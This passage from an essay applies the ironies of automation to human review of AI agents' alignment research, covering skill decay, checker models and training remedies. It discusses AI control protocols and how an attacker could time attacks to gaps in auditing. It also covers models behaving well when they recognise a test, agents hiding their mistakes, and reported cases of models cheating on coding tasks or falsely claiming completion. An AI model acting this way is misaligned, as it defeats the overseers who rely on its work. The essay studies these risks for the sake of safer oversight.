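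A rough calculation from Gan and Gan's numbers suggests that the organisation with the best checker would not gain by maintaining the higher skill anyway. It would lose 6 per period if it missed every error. While the checker worked, the extra skill would raise detection from 99.3 to 99.9 per cent, a saving of about 0.03 per period. At the start of an interruption, the saving would be about 3.2. If every interrupted period were as bad as the first, the saving would average about 0.67 across all periods, almost the same as the extra 0.66 per period needed for upkeep. But the organisation can rebuild its skill during an interruption, so later periods are less bad and the average saving falls below the upkeep.

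This result holds even when managers take full account of the harm they cause. Managers who bear only part of that harm would keep even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30 per cent of the harm keeps a K of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and catches 23 per cent of errors when the checker first fails.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's work on incentives, summarised in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, raises a similar concern. It suggests that more reliable AI makes it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. In their account people stop making the effort, while in Gan and Gan's they lose the ability, and an organisation could have both problems.

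### Lowest expected cost or a guaranteed minimum

Over a long run of working and interrupted periods, the organisation with the most informative checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, and the one with the least informative checker misses 15.0 per cent. During interruptions alone, the organisation with the most informative checker does worse, missing 41.3 per cent against 23.0 per cent. Someone who wants to minimise total errors should therefore prefer the better checker, but anyone who cannot accept a high miss rate during interruptions, because a single missed error could be catastrophic, needs a different rule for choosing.

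Gan and Gan's alternative is a guaranteed minimum detection rate whenever the checker is unavailable. To catch half of all errors at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, √(0.25 + K) has to reach 1.645, so K must be at least 2.46. The organisations with the two weaker checkers already keep that much, so the rule does not raise their costs. For the organisation with the best checker, the rule raises the cost per period by about 15 per cent, from a minimum of 0.70 to about 0.81. That is still well below the 1.20 for the organisation with the intermediate checker, so adopting the best checker lowers costs even with the guarantee.

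Catching half the errors is a weak guarantee, though. Guaranteeing 90 per cent requires a K of 8.31 and guaranteeing 99 per cent requires 15.5, both far more than any of the three organisations maintains.

A minimum is practical because nobody has to estimate how often the checker will fail, which an organisation's records may not show if failures are rare. It also holds if errors are more common during interruptions, for example because one software change both disables the checker and introduces faults. An organisation that planned for a steady rate of errors would then keep too little skill. American reactor rules also set a minimum, but they count shifts and test operators once a year, whereas Gan and Gan would base the amount of practice on how many errors people need to catch.

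The choice matters most if an AI system might cause errors on purpose. Some safety methods, known as AI control, have a weaker but trusted model choose which of a stronger model's outputs people should audit, and assume that an audit will reveal any attack. Gan and Gan point out that such a method could become less safe as the auditors got worse, even if the monitor and the number of audits stayed the same. An attacker who could pick the moment would choose the start of an interruption after a long quiet spell. A minimum on detection would protect against this timing, but not against an attacker who used a kind of error the minimum didn't cover or who tried so many times that some attempts got through.

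### Covering the time before retraining works

In the example above, training begun in one period helps in the next. Gan and Gan also work out what happens when training takes longer to help. Suppose the organisation needs a skill of 1 throughout an interruption, loses 10 per cent of its skill each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after the interruption begins. It then has to make the first four decisions with the skill it already has.

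If it starts with exactly 1, it has 0.9 at the second decision, 0.81 at the third and 0.729 at the fourth. To have 1 left at the fourth decision, it must start with

1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

In general, the starting stock is the required skill divided by the surviving share raised to the power of the lag minus one. The 10 per cent and the four periods are invented, and the answer is sensitive to both. At the 15 per cent loss in the main example, guaranteeing that half the errors are caught for four periods would require a starting K of about 4.0 instead of 2.46.

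Training already under way reduces the surplus needed. If it adds 0.1 at each step, it replaces the 10 per cent the organisation loses, and a starting stock of 1 is enough. Checking by hand during the interruption may also maintain people's skills. But a plan to begin retraining once the checker fails does not help with decisions made before that training takes effect.

### What more false alarms buy

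An organisation can also catch more errors by accepting more false alarms. If reviewers may wrongly flag 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5, the threshold in the formula drops from 1.645 to 0.842. With no change in anyone's skill, the organisation with the best checker catches about 51 per cent of errors at the start of an interruption instead of 21.5, and the one with the intermediate checker catches 79 per cent instead of 50. The K needed for a 90 per cent minimum falls from 8.31 to 4.26.

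The drawback is that reviewers also hold up sound work. Chen and colleagues' agents submitted 1,601 training methods, and if all had been sound, reviewers would have wrongly flagged about 320 at the higher rate and 80 at the lower one. Someone then has to re-examine the flagged work or do without it. This may be acceptable for a short interruption, and an organisation that can wait could go further and accept nothing until the checker returns.

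### Invented numbers and real checkers

Gan and Gan say that all the parameters in the example are illustrative. A "period" could be a week or a year, and nobody has measured the 15 per cent loss in any profession, including endoscopy. Under the model's assumptions, they can prove that a better checker never makes the organisation invest more in skill, but the size of the drop depends on the numbers they chose.

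To measure how well AI reviewers catch errors, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. The best reviewer caught 81.1 per cent of the errors in the machine-learning papers. If it also flagged 5 per cent of sound work, its d′² would be about 6.4, close to the intermediate checker in the model. The 5 per cent is an assumption, because the study measured false positives by judging each point that a reviewer raised on a clean paper, which gives a different rate from the one in the formula.

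The same reviewer caught 91 per cent of the mathematical errors and under 60 per cent of the misreported citations. On the same assumption, its d′² would be about 9 for mathematics and 3.5 for citations, so no single value of G describes the reviewer. Gan and Gan allow for this by treating each kind of error as a separate task.

Some errors may escape every checker. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and all the AI systems he tried missed seven of them. In all seven, he had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. For such errors G is zero every day, so under the model an organisation would keep plenty of the skill needed to find them. But reviewers may learn to notice what is missing through the same close reading that teaches them to catch wrong numbers. If a checker makes that reading unnecessary, they could lose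 both abilities. The model leaves out this possibility, which nobody has tested.

### Whether skill and checker really add up

The rule of adding squares assumes that people combine their own judgement with the checker's evidence optimally. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested this with volunteers who judged whether an image contained more orange or more blue dots. An automated aid with a d′ of 3, which was right 93 per cent of the time, gave them its answer. In the first experiment, the volunteers had a d′ of about 2 on their own, so the rule predicts about √(4 + 9), or 3.6, with the aid, but they reached about 2.6. The shortfall was close to 1 in all three experiments, and in the first two the volunteers would clearly have done better by always accepting the aid's answer.

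Judging dots is very different from reviewing research, but the result suggests that 99.3 per cent is too optimistic for people working with the best checker. The effect on the model's main conclusion is less clear. If reviewers ignore much of what a checker tells them, the organisation gains less from a good one and has more reason to maintain their skill. But their skill adds nothing while the checker works if they defer to it completely, so the organisation then has even less reason to maintain it.

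The rule also assumes that the sources are independent, which matters for an organisation whose backup is a second AI checker. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated individual criticisms of 82 published papers. Pairs of AI reviewers raised the same issue 21 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent for pairs of human reviewers. Litvak's results are more encouraging, since the best single system caught 71 errors and all the systems together caught 93. But he didn't measure false alarms, which would also have accumulated when he pooled the systems.

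### When a better checker makes skill more valuable

The main conclusion requires skill and checker to be substitutes, so that more of one reduces the value of the other. In the model this always holds if the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3 per cent, but it can fail under a stricter limit. Suppose reviewers may wrongly flag only 1 per cent of sound work, which raises the threshold to 2.326. With no checker, training that raises K from 0 to 1 increases detection from 3.4 to 11.3 per cent, a gain of 8 points. With a weak checker whose G is 1, the same training increases it from 11.3 to 20.4 per cent, a gain of 9. The gain is larger because a reviewer without the checker is too far below the threshold for a little more evidence to make much difference, and the checker moves the reviewer closer to it.

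In that range, a better checker can make training more worthwhile. But Gan and Gan show that once the checker and untrained people together catch at least half the errors, improving the checker further again reduces the incentive to maintain skill, however strict the limit on false alarms.

The formula does not cover tools that need an expert to tell serious warnings from trivial ones, as Kirgis and colleagues' AI reviewing tools did. Kim and colleagues likewise found that AI reviewers inflate minor issues. Such checkers may make expertise more valuable than before. Kim and colleagues also call AI reviewers "complements to, not substitutes for, human reviewers", partly because the AI found problems no person had raised. These reviewers could still be substitutes in Gan and Gan's sense, because a checker that finds different errors still leaves fewer for people to catch.

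The argument also depends on people contributing while the checker works. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model workers whose skill the firm needs only when its AI fails. They separate the AI's capability (how good its work is) from its reliability (how often it works at all). Greater capability doesn't make failures rarer, so it doesn't by itself reduce the need for a fallback. If workers can change employers and prefer jobs that build their skills, a more capable AI can lead firms to keep people more involved, because there is more to learn from it. More reliable AI does reduce the need for a fallback, but in the model it can also improve the conditions for learning.

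### Failures that nobody notices

Gan and Gan's calculations assume the organisation knows its checker is unavailable, so it starts rebuilding and can choose to accept more false alarms. Neither happens if the checker keeps running but no longer detects a certain kind of error, perhaps because the research has moved on to methods it wasn't built for. Reviewers could then do worse than the formula predicts for people with no checker at all, because they would take the lack of warnings as a sign that the work is sound. Skraaning and Jamieson argued that failures of this kind deserve more attention from automation researchers.

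Gan and Gan propose testing the checker as well as the people. An organisation would take recent work that it has verified, plant known errors in some of it (seeded errors), and score the checker and the reviewers separately. A fall in the checker's d′ would reveal the problem before anyone declared an outage. The same test gives a reviewer's K, which is the square of their unaided d′ minus 0.25.

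Such tests need many cases. With 100 flawed and 100 sound ones, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 at the intermediate organisation's level of skill. That is precise enough to show that the organisation falls short of a 90 per cent minimum, but not to detect the skill lost in a single period without practice. To detect that loss, the organisation would have to wait longer between tests, use more cases or combine the results of several people.

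Gan and Gan propose testing the model by giving teams a checker in random order and measuring everyone's unaided detection before and after. If scores held up even though the teams practised less, the loss of skill that the model depends on would be too small to matter for that task.

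## Where alignment research resembles the older cases and where it differs

Bainbridge's argument applies in full only when a job meets several conditions at once. A machine has taken over the routine work, and the people left in charge have lost the skill they kept up by doing it, or never acquired it. The machine fails rarely or without any sign. Whoever takes over has little time to think, and stopping is dangerous or expensive. The person watching also can't reliably tell whether the machine is right. Each of the older occupations meets some of these conditions, and alignment research meets a different set.

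| | Plant and reactor operators | Airline pilots | Endoscopists | Programmers | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the machine removed routine practice? | Largely | Largely | No, they still search the bowel | Largely, for writing code | For running experiments, but less for choosing what to measure |
| Do skills fade or fail to form? | Plausible, rarely measured | Thinking skills are weak, probably from disuse | Disputed | One experiment found poorer learning; fading unmeasured | Unmeasured |
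| How do failures show? | Rare, usually with an alarm | Rare, usually with a warning | Missed polyps give no sign | Common; tests reveal some | Common; the most serious may give no sign |
| How fast must a person take over? | Seconds to hours | Seconds to minutes | During the examination | Usually hours or days | Usually days, but faster during a training run |
| Is there a cheap, safe stop? | At some plants | Not in the air | Yes, by working without the AI | Usually, by rejecting the change | For one study, yes; for a whole programme, not in a race |
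| Can the monitor judge correctness? | The results, but often not the computer's decisions | Usually, by comparing instruments | Yes, for polyps they find | Partly, through tests | Benchmark scores, yes; what they imply about a stronger model, poorly |

Researchers have more time than pilots and can stop more easily, but their failures are harder to see. The evidence on skill is thin for them, as it is for nearly everyone in the table. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to using AI at each stage of a research project, predicts that a junior researcher who hands over the reading to AI may not develop a judgement of the field, and that one who hands over the planning of experiments may not learn what makes evidence decisive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that experts rely on AI too much in areas slightly outside their expertise, and an alignment researcher who reviews agents'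 work on several topics will often be in that position.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists missing feedback among the causes of lost expertise. Of these causes, it could affect alignment researchers the most. A programmer who approves a bad change may find out when the program crashes, but a researcher who approves a misleading safety result may never learn of the mistake.

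### Time to think and the option to stop

Bainbridge ended her paper with an observation that favours researchers. She wrote that "humans working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers" and that they do less well when hurried. The crew of Air France 447 had less than five minutes, and the aircraft was falling for most of that time. A research paper doesn't change while someone reviews it, and a researcher who has lost track of an agent's work can read the code, repeat an experiment or ask a colleague.

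Monitoring large training runs is an exception, and is close to work in a control room. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes it as tricky work that relies on rules of thumb and interventions on the fly. The time for unhurried review also ends when somebody uses a result to train the next model. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw in a trained model is expensive to remove, because the laboratory has to retrain the model, and that the laboratory may not detect the flaw at all.

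Reviewers and laboratories can stop work in ways that a pilot cannot. A reviewer who doubts a study can easily leave it out, and a laboratory can pause much more. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The same month, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

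But OpenAI's pause followed an attack by its own agents on another company, Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack before OpenAI found out that its agents were probably responsible. By contrast, when a safety test wrongly clears a model, nobody is harmed right away, so nobody outside the laboratory complains.

A laboratory that pauses also falls behind if its competitors carry on. Transformer reports that racing laboratories may have to automate more of their safety research to keep up with progress elsewhere. Carlsmith considers slowing down extremely important even if AI can do alignment research, because rushing that research would be very dangerous, but he doubts that laboratories will manage a long global pause. Pausing the alignment agents alone could even do harm, since the work on more capable models would get further ahead of the work on making them safe. Bainbridge recommended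 automatic shutdown only where it was simple and cheap, but giving alignment research more time requires pausing the development of more capable models, which is expensive.

### More work than people can check

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing agents' work for errors. Their "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. A laboratory's capacity for oversight consists of its people's expertise and time and its monitoring tools. A laboratory may have this capacity and not use it, because review costs money or people are careless.

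The ironies of automation mainly concern people's capacity to monitor automated work and take over when needed. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop doing hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code that they need to spot errors. But the gap between what researchers can oversee and what needs oversight can widen even if they lose no skill. Agents produce more experiments and more decisions for people to review, and if AI progress speeds up, each decision may matter more. This problem hardly arises in Bainbridge's paper because an industrial plant makes roughly the same demands on its operators from year to year.

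Automation could also narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write routine code could spend that time on review, though Chan and colleagues note that these researchers might use it to make models more capable instead. Agents leave extensive logs, and a laboratory can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. Agents may also eventually make fewer errors than people. Chan and colleagues don't claim to know which effects will be larger, and in March 2026 they found little data on how often AI-introduced errors escape human review.

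Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of agents' work to cause trouble long before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* found that people at a software company reviewed a smaller share of the code as output grew, although the company's revert rate did not rise. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a paper on AI systems that develop AI, describes how researchers still make the decisions, but each one rests on a longer chain of agents' work than one person can inspect closely.

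Research is easier to supervise than a flight because reviewers have more time, but a high volume of papers uses up that time. A reviewer with a week for one paper can reconstruct the whole argument. With forty papers that week, the same reviewer has about an hour for each and will probably rely on the summaries and automated checks.

### No alarm and nothing to count

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, attributed these difficulties to poor feedback rather than to automation itself. He argued that automatic equipment works well under normal conditions but gives the people in charge too little feedback, so they struggle when it reaches its limits. On this account, designers could keep the automation and improve the feedback. That works for Bainbridge's leaking tank, because the position of the inlet valve could be measured and displayed.

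In alignment research, the most important measurement may be unavailable. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely put a powerful AI system in a situation where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does. Researchers instead run honesty tests, study small models trained to misbehave, or examine a model's internal workings, and then have to judge what the results imply for the system they care about.

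People who work on making models more capable have an easier job, because they can train a model, score it and adjust. A reader of Carlsmith's essay adds in a comment that this work is eventually tested against objective measures such as revenue, and that its researchers can recover from a failure and try again. Researchers can evaluate alignment only by human judgement, which may be faulty.

Other sciences also rely on fallible judgement, and they correct themselves over time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. The belief lasted until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 undermined it. Physicists could be wrong for that long without disaster, but if an AI laboratory wrongly concludes that a dangerous system is safe and releases it, the correction may come too late.

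This argument is mostly about future systems. Current models misbehave in ways that people can count, so reviewers get some feedback. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and in 29 per cent GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. Reviewers would get less feedback from a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test.

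Good feedback also helps people correct their own mistakes. Bainbridge noted that operators working by hand often saw the effects of their actions within seconds and corrected their errors. She cited cases in which people made the same types of error when setting up automatic equipment but did not notice because they got no feedback. A researcher who gives an agent a badly worded question may likewise not notice the mistake until the agent has answered, and perhaps not even then.

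### Errors where reviewers look least

Bowkis and colleagues set out a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people assess how likely the next is to be scheming, that is, to be pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that the plan could fail even if the current agents are not scheming, because the assessment could be convincing but wrong.

In the early stages of automation, people keep the hard-to-supervise tasks, the judgements that everything else depends on. They decide whether an experiment's results will hold outside it, whether a model has improved or has only learned to score well, and whether the evidence as a whole is enough. Bainbridge similarly argued that automating the easy parts of a plant operator's job can make the difficult parts harder.

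Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to remove only the mistakes that people notice. Reviewers would then catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes, even if they were as skilled as before. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would catch 80. If training removes 70 of those 80 and none of the others, the agent makes 30 mistakes and reviewers catch 10 of them, so their success rate falls from 80 to 33 per cent.

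The research in this example has improved, since there are 70 fewer mistakes and the number of hidden ones has not risen. It becomes dangerous if reviewers start checking less because they see that the agent is usually right. Hidden mistakes would also multiply if the laboratory used the agent to produce ten times as many papers, or if training taught the agent to make its mistakes less visible instead of avoiding them. None of the older occupations has this last problem, because a valve is no more likely to stick just because operators seldom look at it.

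Mistakes shared by agents are a further danger. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a one in ten chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a one in ten chance that the theory is false and makes them all wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make more shared mistakes than people do, because agents share training data and internal settings. A reviewer could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but would then be trusting the agent's choice.

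Reviewers who know all this might give AI research little weight. The laboratory would then have thousands of papers and not much more confidence than before, which would be a waste but not a catastrophe. The failure that Bowkis and colleagues describe happens only if people believe the results, and a laboratory under pressure to release a model has a reason to believe them.

### A test file with a revealing name

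In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes a test of whether a model is scheming and saves it as `scheming_test.py`. If the model under test can see that name, perhaps by listing the files in its folder, it may guess that it is being tested and behave well for that reason. The agent then truthfully reports that the model did not scheme, and reviewers would have to notice that the file name could have affected the result.

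Ordinary review would probably miss this. Rerunning the test would give the same result, and an automated comparison would show that the code matches the write-up. A programmer might approve of the name, because it describes what the file contains.

To object, a reviewer has to know that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which Chan and colleagues list as a weakness of tests for misbehaviour. The reviewer can learn that by reading, but working out what the tested model could see while it worked is harder, because a summary is unlikely to mention it. Researchers learn to ask about this by building such tests, reading the tested model's output line by line, and finding that a leak had produced a result they believed. Someone who has only read agents' reports has not had that experience. A reviewer who suspects a leak can easily check by renaming the file and running the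 test again.

Bowkis and colleagues say that a human researcher is unlikely to choose such a name, but they offer no evidence, and a newcomer might well choose it. Laboratories can also search for revealing file names automatically now that they know about them. Other leaks will be harder to find. Models can sometimes tell from subtle clues who wrote a text, so the wording of a test might reveal that it is a test even if the file name doesn't. Bainbridge faced the same difficulty, since trainers could not simulate faults that nobody had foreseen.

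Nobody knows how many alignment researchers would catch such a flaw. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed giving safety researchers faulty AI outputs without warning, to see whether they noticed, but its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form.

### Research that is easier to check

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks people can judge much of alignment research well. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. People judge some work by whether a score goes up, as in the study in which Anthropic's agents tried to improve results on alignment benchmarks. Much alignment research is more like ordinary experimental science, where reviewers ask whether the experiment was well designed, what the result means and what it predicts, and further experiments can settle many of their disagreements. He calls this empirical alignment research and points out that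 people have a fairly strong record of judging such science.

Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual work, such as arguments about how a future system might go wrong. No experiment or proof can yet test these arguments, so people can only think about them and argue. Philosophers and political thinkers have worked this way for centuries and still disagree about a great deal. Conceptual work can become testable, though. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as testable because it made predictions that people could check.

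Carlsmith would therefore automate empirical research first and use it to improve the methods for checking everything else. For example, agents could run many experiments on whether people judge difficult questions better when two AI systems argue opposite sides. He is cautiously optimistic that laboratories can build trustworthy AI researchers as good as the best human experts without relying on major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

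His view contradicts the premise that the monitor can't judge correctness, at least for empirical work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* partly supports it. Africa and Voudouris could tell that the agent's paper was bad without a benchmark score.

But scientists built the record that Carlsmith relies on while doing research themselves. The people who reviewed physics papers also ran experiments or worked through the theory. Bainbridge's warning about former manual operators applies here, because a good record among practising researchers does not show how well people would judge research they no longer do. Carlsmith also notes that reviewers usually have good evidence that a colleague was trying to get a paper right, and have less such evidence about an AI.

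Bowkis and colleagues would add that empirical work is full of small judgements, such as which behaviour to look for and how to interpret a model's answers. Carlsmith agrees that the final step, combining diverse evidence into an accurate estimate of risk, is at least partly conceptual. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the earlier work people can check.

### AI checkers as the fallback

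Another objection is that the fallback doesn't have to be a person. If AI reviewers can find the errors, it matters little whether people still can. Some evidence supports this. Chen and colleagues used automated checkers to screen far more training methods than their team could have rerun by hand. An AI reviewer can also check every line of every draft, which would be tedious for a person.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how to measure the time AI saves, included a test in which one AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had to find errors that the experimenters had planted in a smaller model's drafts. Nine look-ups covered every line of a draft.

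| Look-ups allowed | Share of faulty drafts caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The reviewer therefore found every error when it made every look-up. But its instructions counted each look-up as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check took 27 minutes and was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts were faulty (27 divided by 600). When the experimenters told it that 3 per cent were faulty, although the true figure was 30 per cent, it made about seven fewer look-ups per draft.

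The reviewer was responding sensibly to false information. A laboratory could mislead its checker in the same way without meaning to, by saying that errors are rare because few have been found. It could avoid this by requiring a full check every time, though that would take more work. But a full check requires a source to check against, and none exists for deciding what an honesty test's results imply about a stronger model.

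AI reviewers are a good replacement for people who look for specified errors in code or references. The case for replacing people is much weaker on tasks that are hard to supervise. Researchers have proposed breaking such tasks into smaller pieces that people can judge, or having AI systems debate each other. According to Bodkin and colleagues, there is no documented case of a leading laboratory using these methods in production. Bowkis and colleagues write that existing methods can't combine pieces of evidence whose errors are related.

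A laboratory would still need somebody to notice when its checker stopped working, as Bainbridge said of alarms. It could use a second checker for this, provided the two didn't share blind spots. One reason not to put this off is that, in Gan and Gan's model, a better checker reduces an organisation's incentive to keep its people able to check.

### The comparison with compilers

Early programmers wrote instructions close to those the processor carries out. Later, they wrote in languages closer to English or mathematics, and a program called a compiler translated their code. Most programmers lost the older skill or never learned it, and they now write far more complicated software. Chan and colleagues use this history to suggest that AI could improve oversight, and some researchers expect their own skills to move to a higher level in the same way. On this view, the old skills fade, but no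 one will need them to take over from the AI.

The comparison with compilers matters because it shows that losing a skill can be harmless. Chan and colleagues note in a footnote that compiler bugs still occur and can cause subtle problems, but are rare. However, people came to trust compilers under favourable conditions. A programming language's rules determine what a program should do, so people can check whether the compiler has translated it correctly. Millions of people also use the same compilers and report faults.

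A request to a research agent leaves most of the decisions open. "Find out whether this model is honest" doesn't specify which questions to ask, which answers count as lies, or how many lies would be too many. The agent makes these decisions, and nobody can look up whether they are correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in their interviews with developers, whose agents sometimes departed from a plan the developer had approved.

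The comparison also assumes that people can acquire the higher skill without the lower one. In Casner and colleagues' simulator, the pilots' hand control had survived fairly well, but they had trouble with the higher-level work of navigating and diagnosing faults. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who asked an AI assistant about concepts but fixed their own errors did better on the quiz than those who handed over all the coding. This suggests that people can safely give up some lower-level work, such as remembering syntax, but that they learn to judge by doing other work, such as diagnosing errors. Nobody has yet worked out which tasks in alignment research belong in each group.

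### When no person could take over

The most radical objection is that takeover will stop being realistic. If agents become far better than people at research, no amount of practice will let a person redo their work or usefully step in, so training for takeover would be pointless. *Atria Dawn* warns that people could become reviewers "who can only say 'yes'".

This is already partly true on scored problems. Chen and colleagues' agents beat the best human proposals for every failure on which they were compared, although the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. It is not yet true on open-ended questions, at least for the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. A person who can't redo the work may also still be able to take over by rejecting a bad result. Carlsmith thinks humans could in principle usefully supervise even significantly superhuman AI researchers.

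If the objection proves right, it confirms Bainbridge's point that the monitor's task is impossible. Where no person could respond in time, she thought a plant needed a reliable automatic response, and that it should not be built without one if the consequences of failure were unacceptable. The equivalent for alignment would be to establish that the agents are trustworthy before people give up their part in the work, because nobody could step in to fix it afterwards.

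People would also have to decide when that point had come. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They argue that approval means nothing if the people who give it don't understand what they are approving. In Bowkis and colleagues' plan, each generation of agents supplies evidence about the next, so an early mistake could affect every later assessment. The researchers who judge the first few generations therefore need their skills the most, even if nobody can take over from the generations that follow.

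## What the classic remedies offer alignment researchers

Most of the remedies that engineers and psychologists proposed for operators address only one or two of the four problems: skill decay, skills that never form, lost situation awareness and automation bias. Few have been properly tested, and there seems to be no published trial of any of them with people who review AI agents' research.

### Handing work back at intervals

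Bainbridge's preferred remedy was a short period of manual control in every shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested something similar in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked after the engines, and they had to notice when that system failed.

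Everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then switched it back to automatic. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. For the rest, the engine task stayed automatic. All the groups caught few failures in their first 40 minutes with the automation. After the ten minutes of manual work, the two groups that had done it caught significantly more.

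The ten minutes can't have restored a faded skill, because skills don't fade in 40 minutes. They probably got people to look at the engine readings again, which would treat automation bias and perhaps lost situation awareness. Bainbridge recommended hands-on work mainly to maintain manual skill, so the experiment supports her remedy, but for a different benefit.

Telling people to be careful doesn't seem to prevent overreliance on automation. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found that people become complacent when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. Citing the same review, Gan and Gan note that experts also defer to imperfect aids, and that neither training nor instructions have prevented this.

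A researcher who oversees five agents' projects while writing up a sixth works under that kind of load. The laboratory could occasionally hand part of a project back to the researcher, such as grading 50 of a trained model's answers for honesty before seeing the agent's grades. Participants in the 1996 experiment took back the same task they later monitored, so it probably matters which part the researcher takes back. Writing training code by hand is unlikely to help someone notice that a benchmark rewards refusing every request.

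Ten minutes out of 90 would be about four and a half hours of a 40-hour week. Nobody knows whether that is the right share for research, but it suggests researchers could spare the time for the remedy if the pieces of work are small. Someone in a simulator can resume a task within seconds, whereas a researcher may need a day to understand an agent's code before doing anything useful with it.

In a chapter of *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (edited by Scerbo and Mouloua, 1999), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Brian Hilburn warned that badly timed help or handbacks could make performance worse. They described an experiment in which air traffic controllers had a lighter workload when a decision aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always available. By the same logic, a laboratory should hand work back to its researchers in quiet weeks, because a reviewer who has to grade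 50 answers the day before a release will probably rush them.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of automation that varies how much it does as circumstances change. Compared with fixed automation or manual control, this kind of automation improved safety-related results, such as noticing critical events, by a modest 0.30 standard deviations or so (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). Systems that changed the division of work in response to a person's performance helped least, and some people found them stressful. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term, and only two tested people on the manual task afterwards. One found no difference between varying and fixed automation, and the other found slightly worse manual performance after varying automation.

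Handing work back to reviewers is a reasonable way to keep them alert, but its effect on skill decay is almost unstudied. A laboratory could make it compulsory by requiring a minimum amount of practice. For example, it might rule that nobody can approve a safety test unless they have built or rerun one by hand in the past three months. Regulators already enforce such minimums for pilots and reactor operators, but they count landings and shifts, which may not exercise the skill a person will need.

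### Repeating studies whose answers are known

Bainbridge recommended simulators where hands-on work was impractical. The equivalent for a researcher is a past study with a problem that was found later. A trainee receives the materials as they stood before the discovery, decides what to believe, and then learns what the problem was.

Chen and colleagues' project would supply good cases, such as the prompt-injection method that scored well on one benchmark and badly on two others. The trainee would read the code, the write-up and the good score, then say whether a laboratory should adopt the method and what it should check first. The trainer would then reveal the other two scores. Kirgis and colleagues' two rejected papers would make harder cases. Trainees could compare their objections with those of researchers who had spent months on the same questions.

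Exercises like these address both skill decay and skills that never formed. Gan and Gan cite reviews that support the general idea. One found that people lose unused mental skills, and skills that depend on accuracy, faster than physical ones, which suggests that reviewers need refreshers at least as much as pilots do. Another found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. Neither review was about research. Gan and Gan add that designed exercises may not cover the range of cases people meet in routine work, so trainers have to check coverage for each task rather than rely on course hours.

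As with Bainbridge's simulators, the exercise only needs to be as realistic as the fault requires. A finished paper with its data is enough to practise spotting leaked test data. Someone who will oversee a large training run needs a replay in which the measurements arrive gradually and they have to decide, before the outcome is clear, whether to stop the run.

Trainees who know that every case contains a fault will learn to object to everything, so the cases must include sound studies. Cases that everyone in the field has read about are useless. Trainees may also learn to recognize only a few familiar faults. Casner and colleagues suspected that this was a problem with the airline training that had not helped the pilots in their study deal with failed instruments. A trainer can reduce the risk by not saying what kind of fault to look for, but the training still cannot cover faults that nobody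 has foreseen.

The exercises also have to come before the automated checker fails, for the reason that Gan and Gan's reserve calculation gives.

### Planted errors

Airport security screeners look at thousands of X-ray images that almost never show a weapon. Many airports therefore use software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The software tells screeners who flag the bag that the threat was fake, and tells those who let it through that they missed it. The airport records the catches and misses, so it can estimate how many threats each screener catches during ordinary work.

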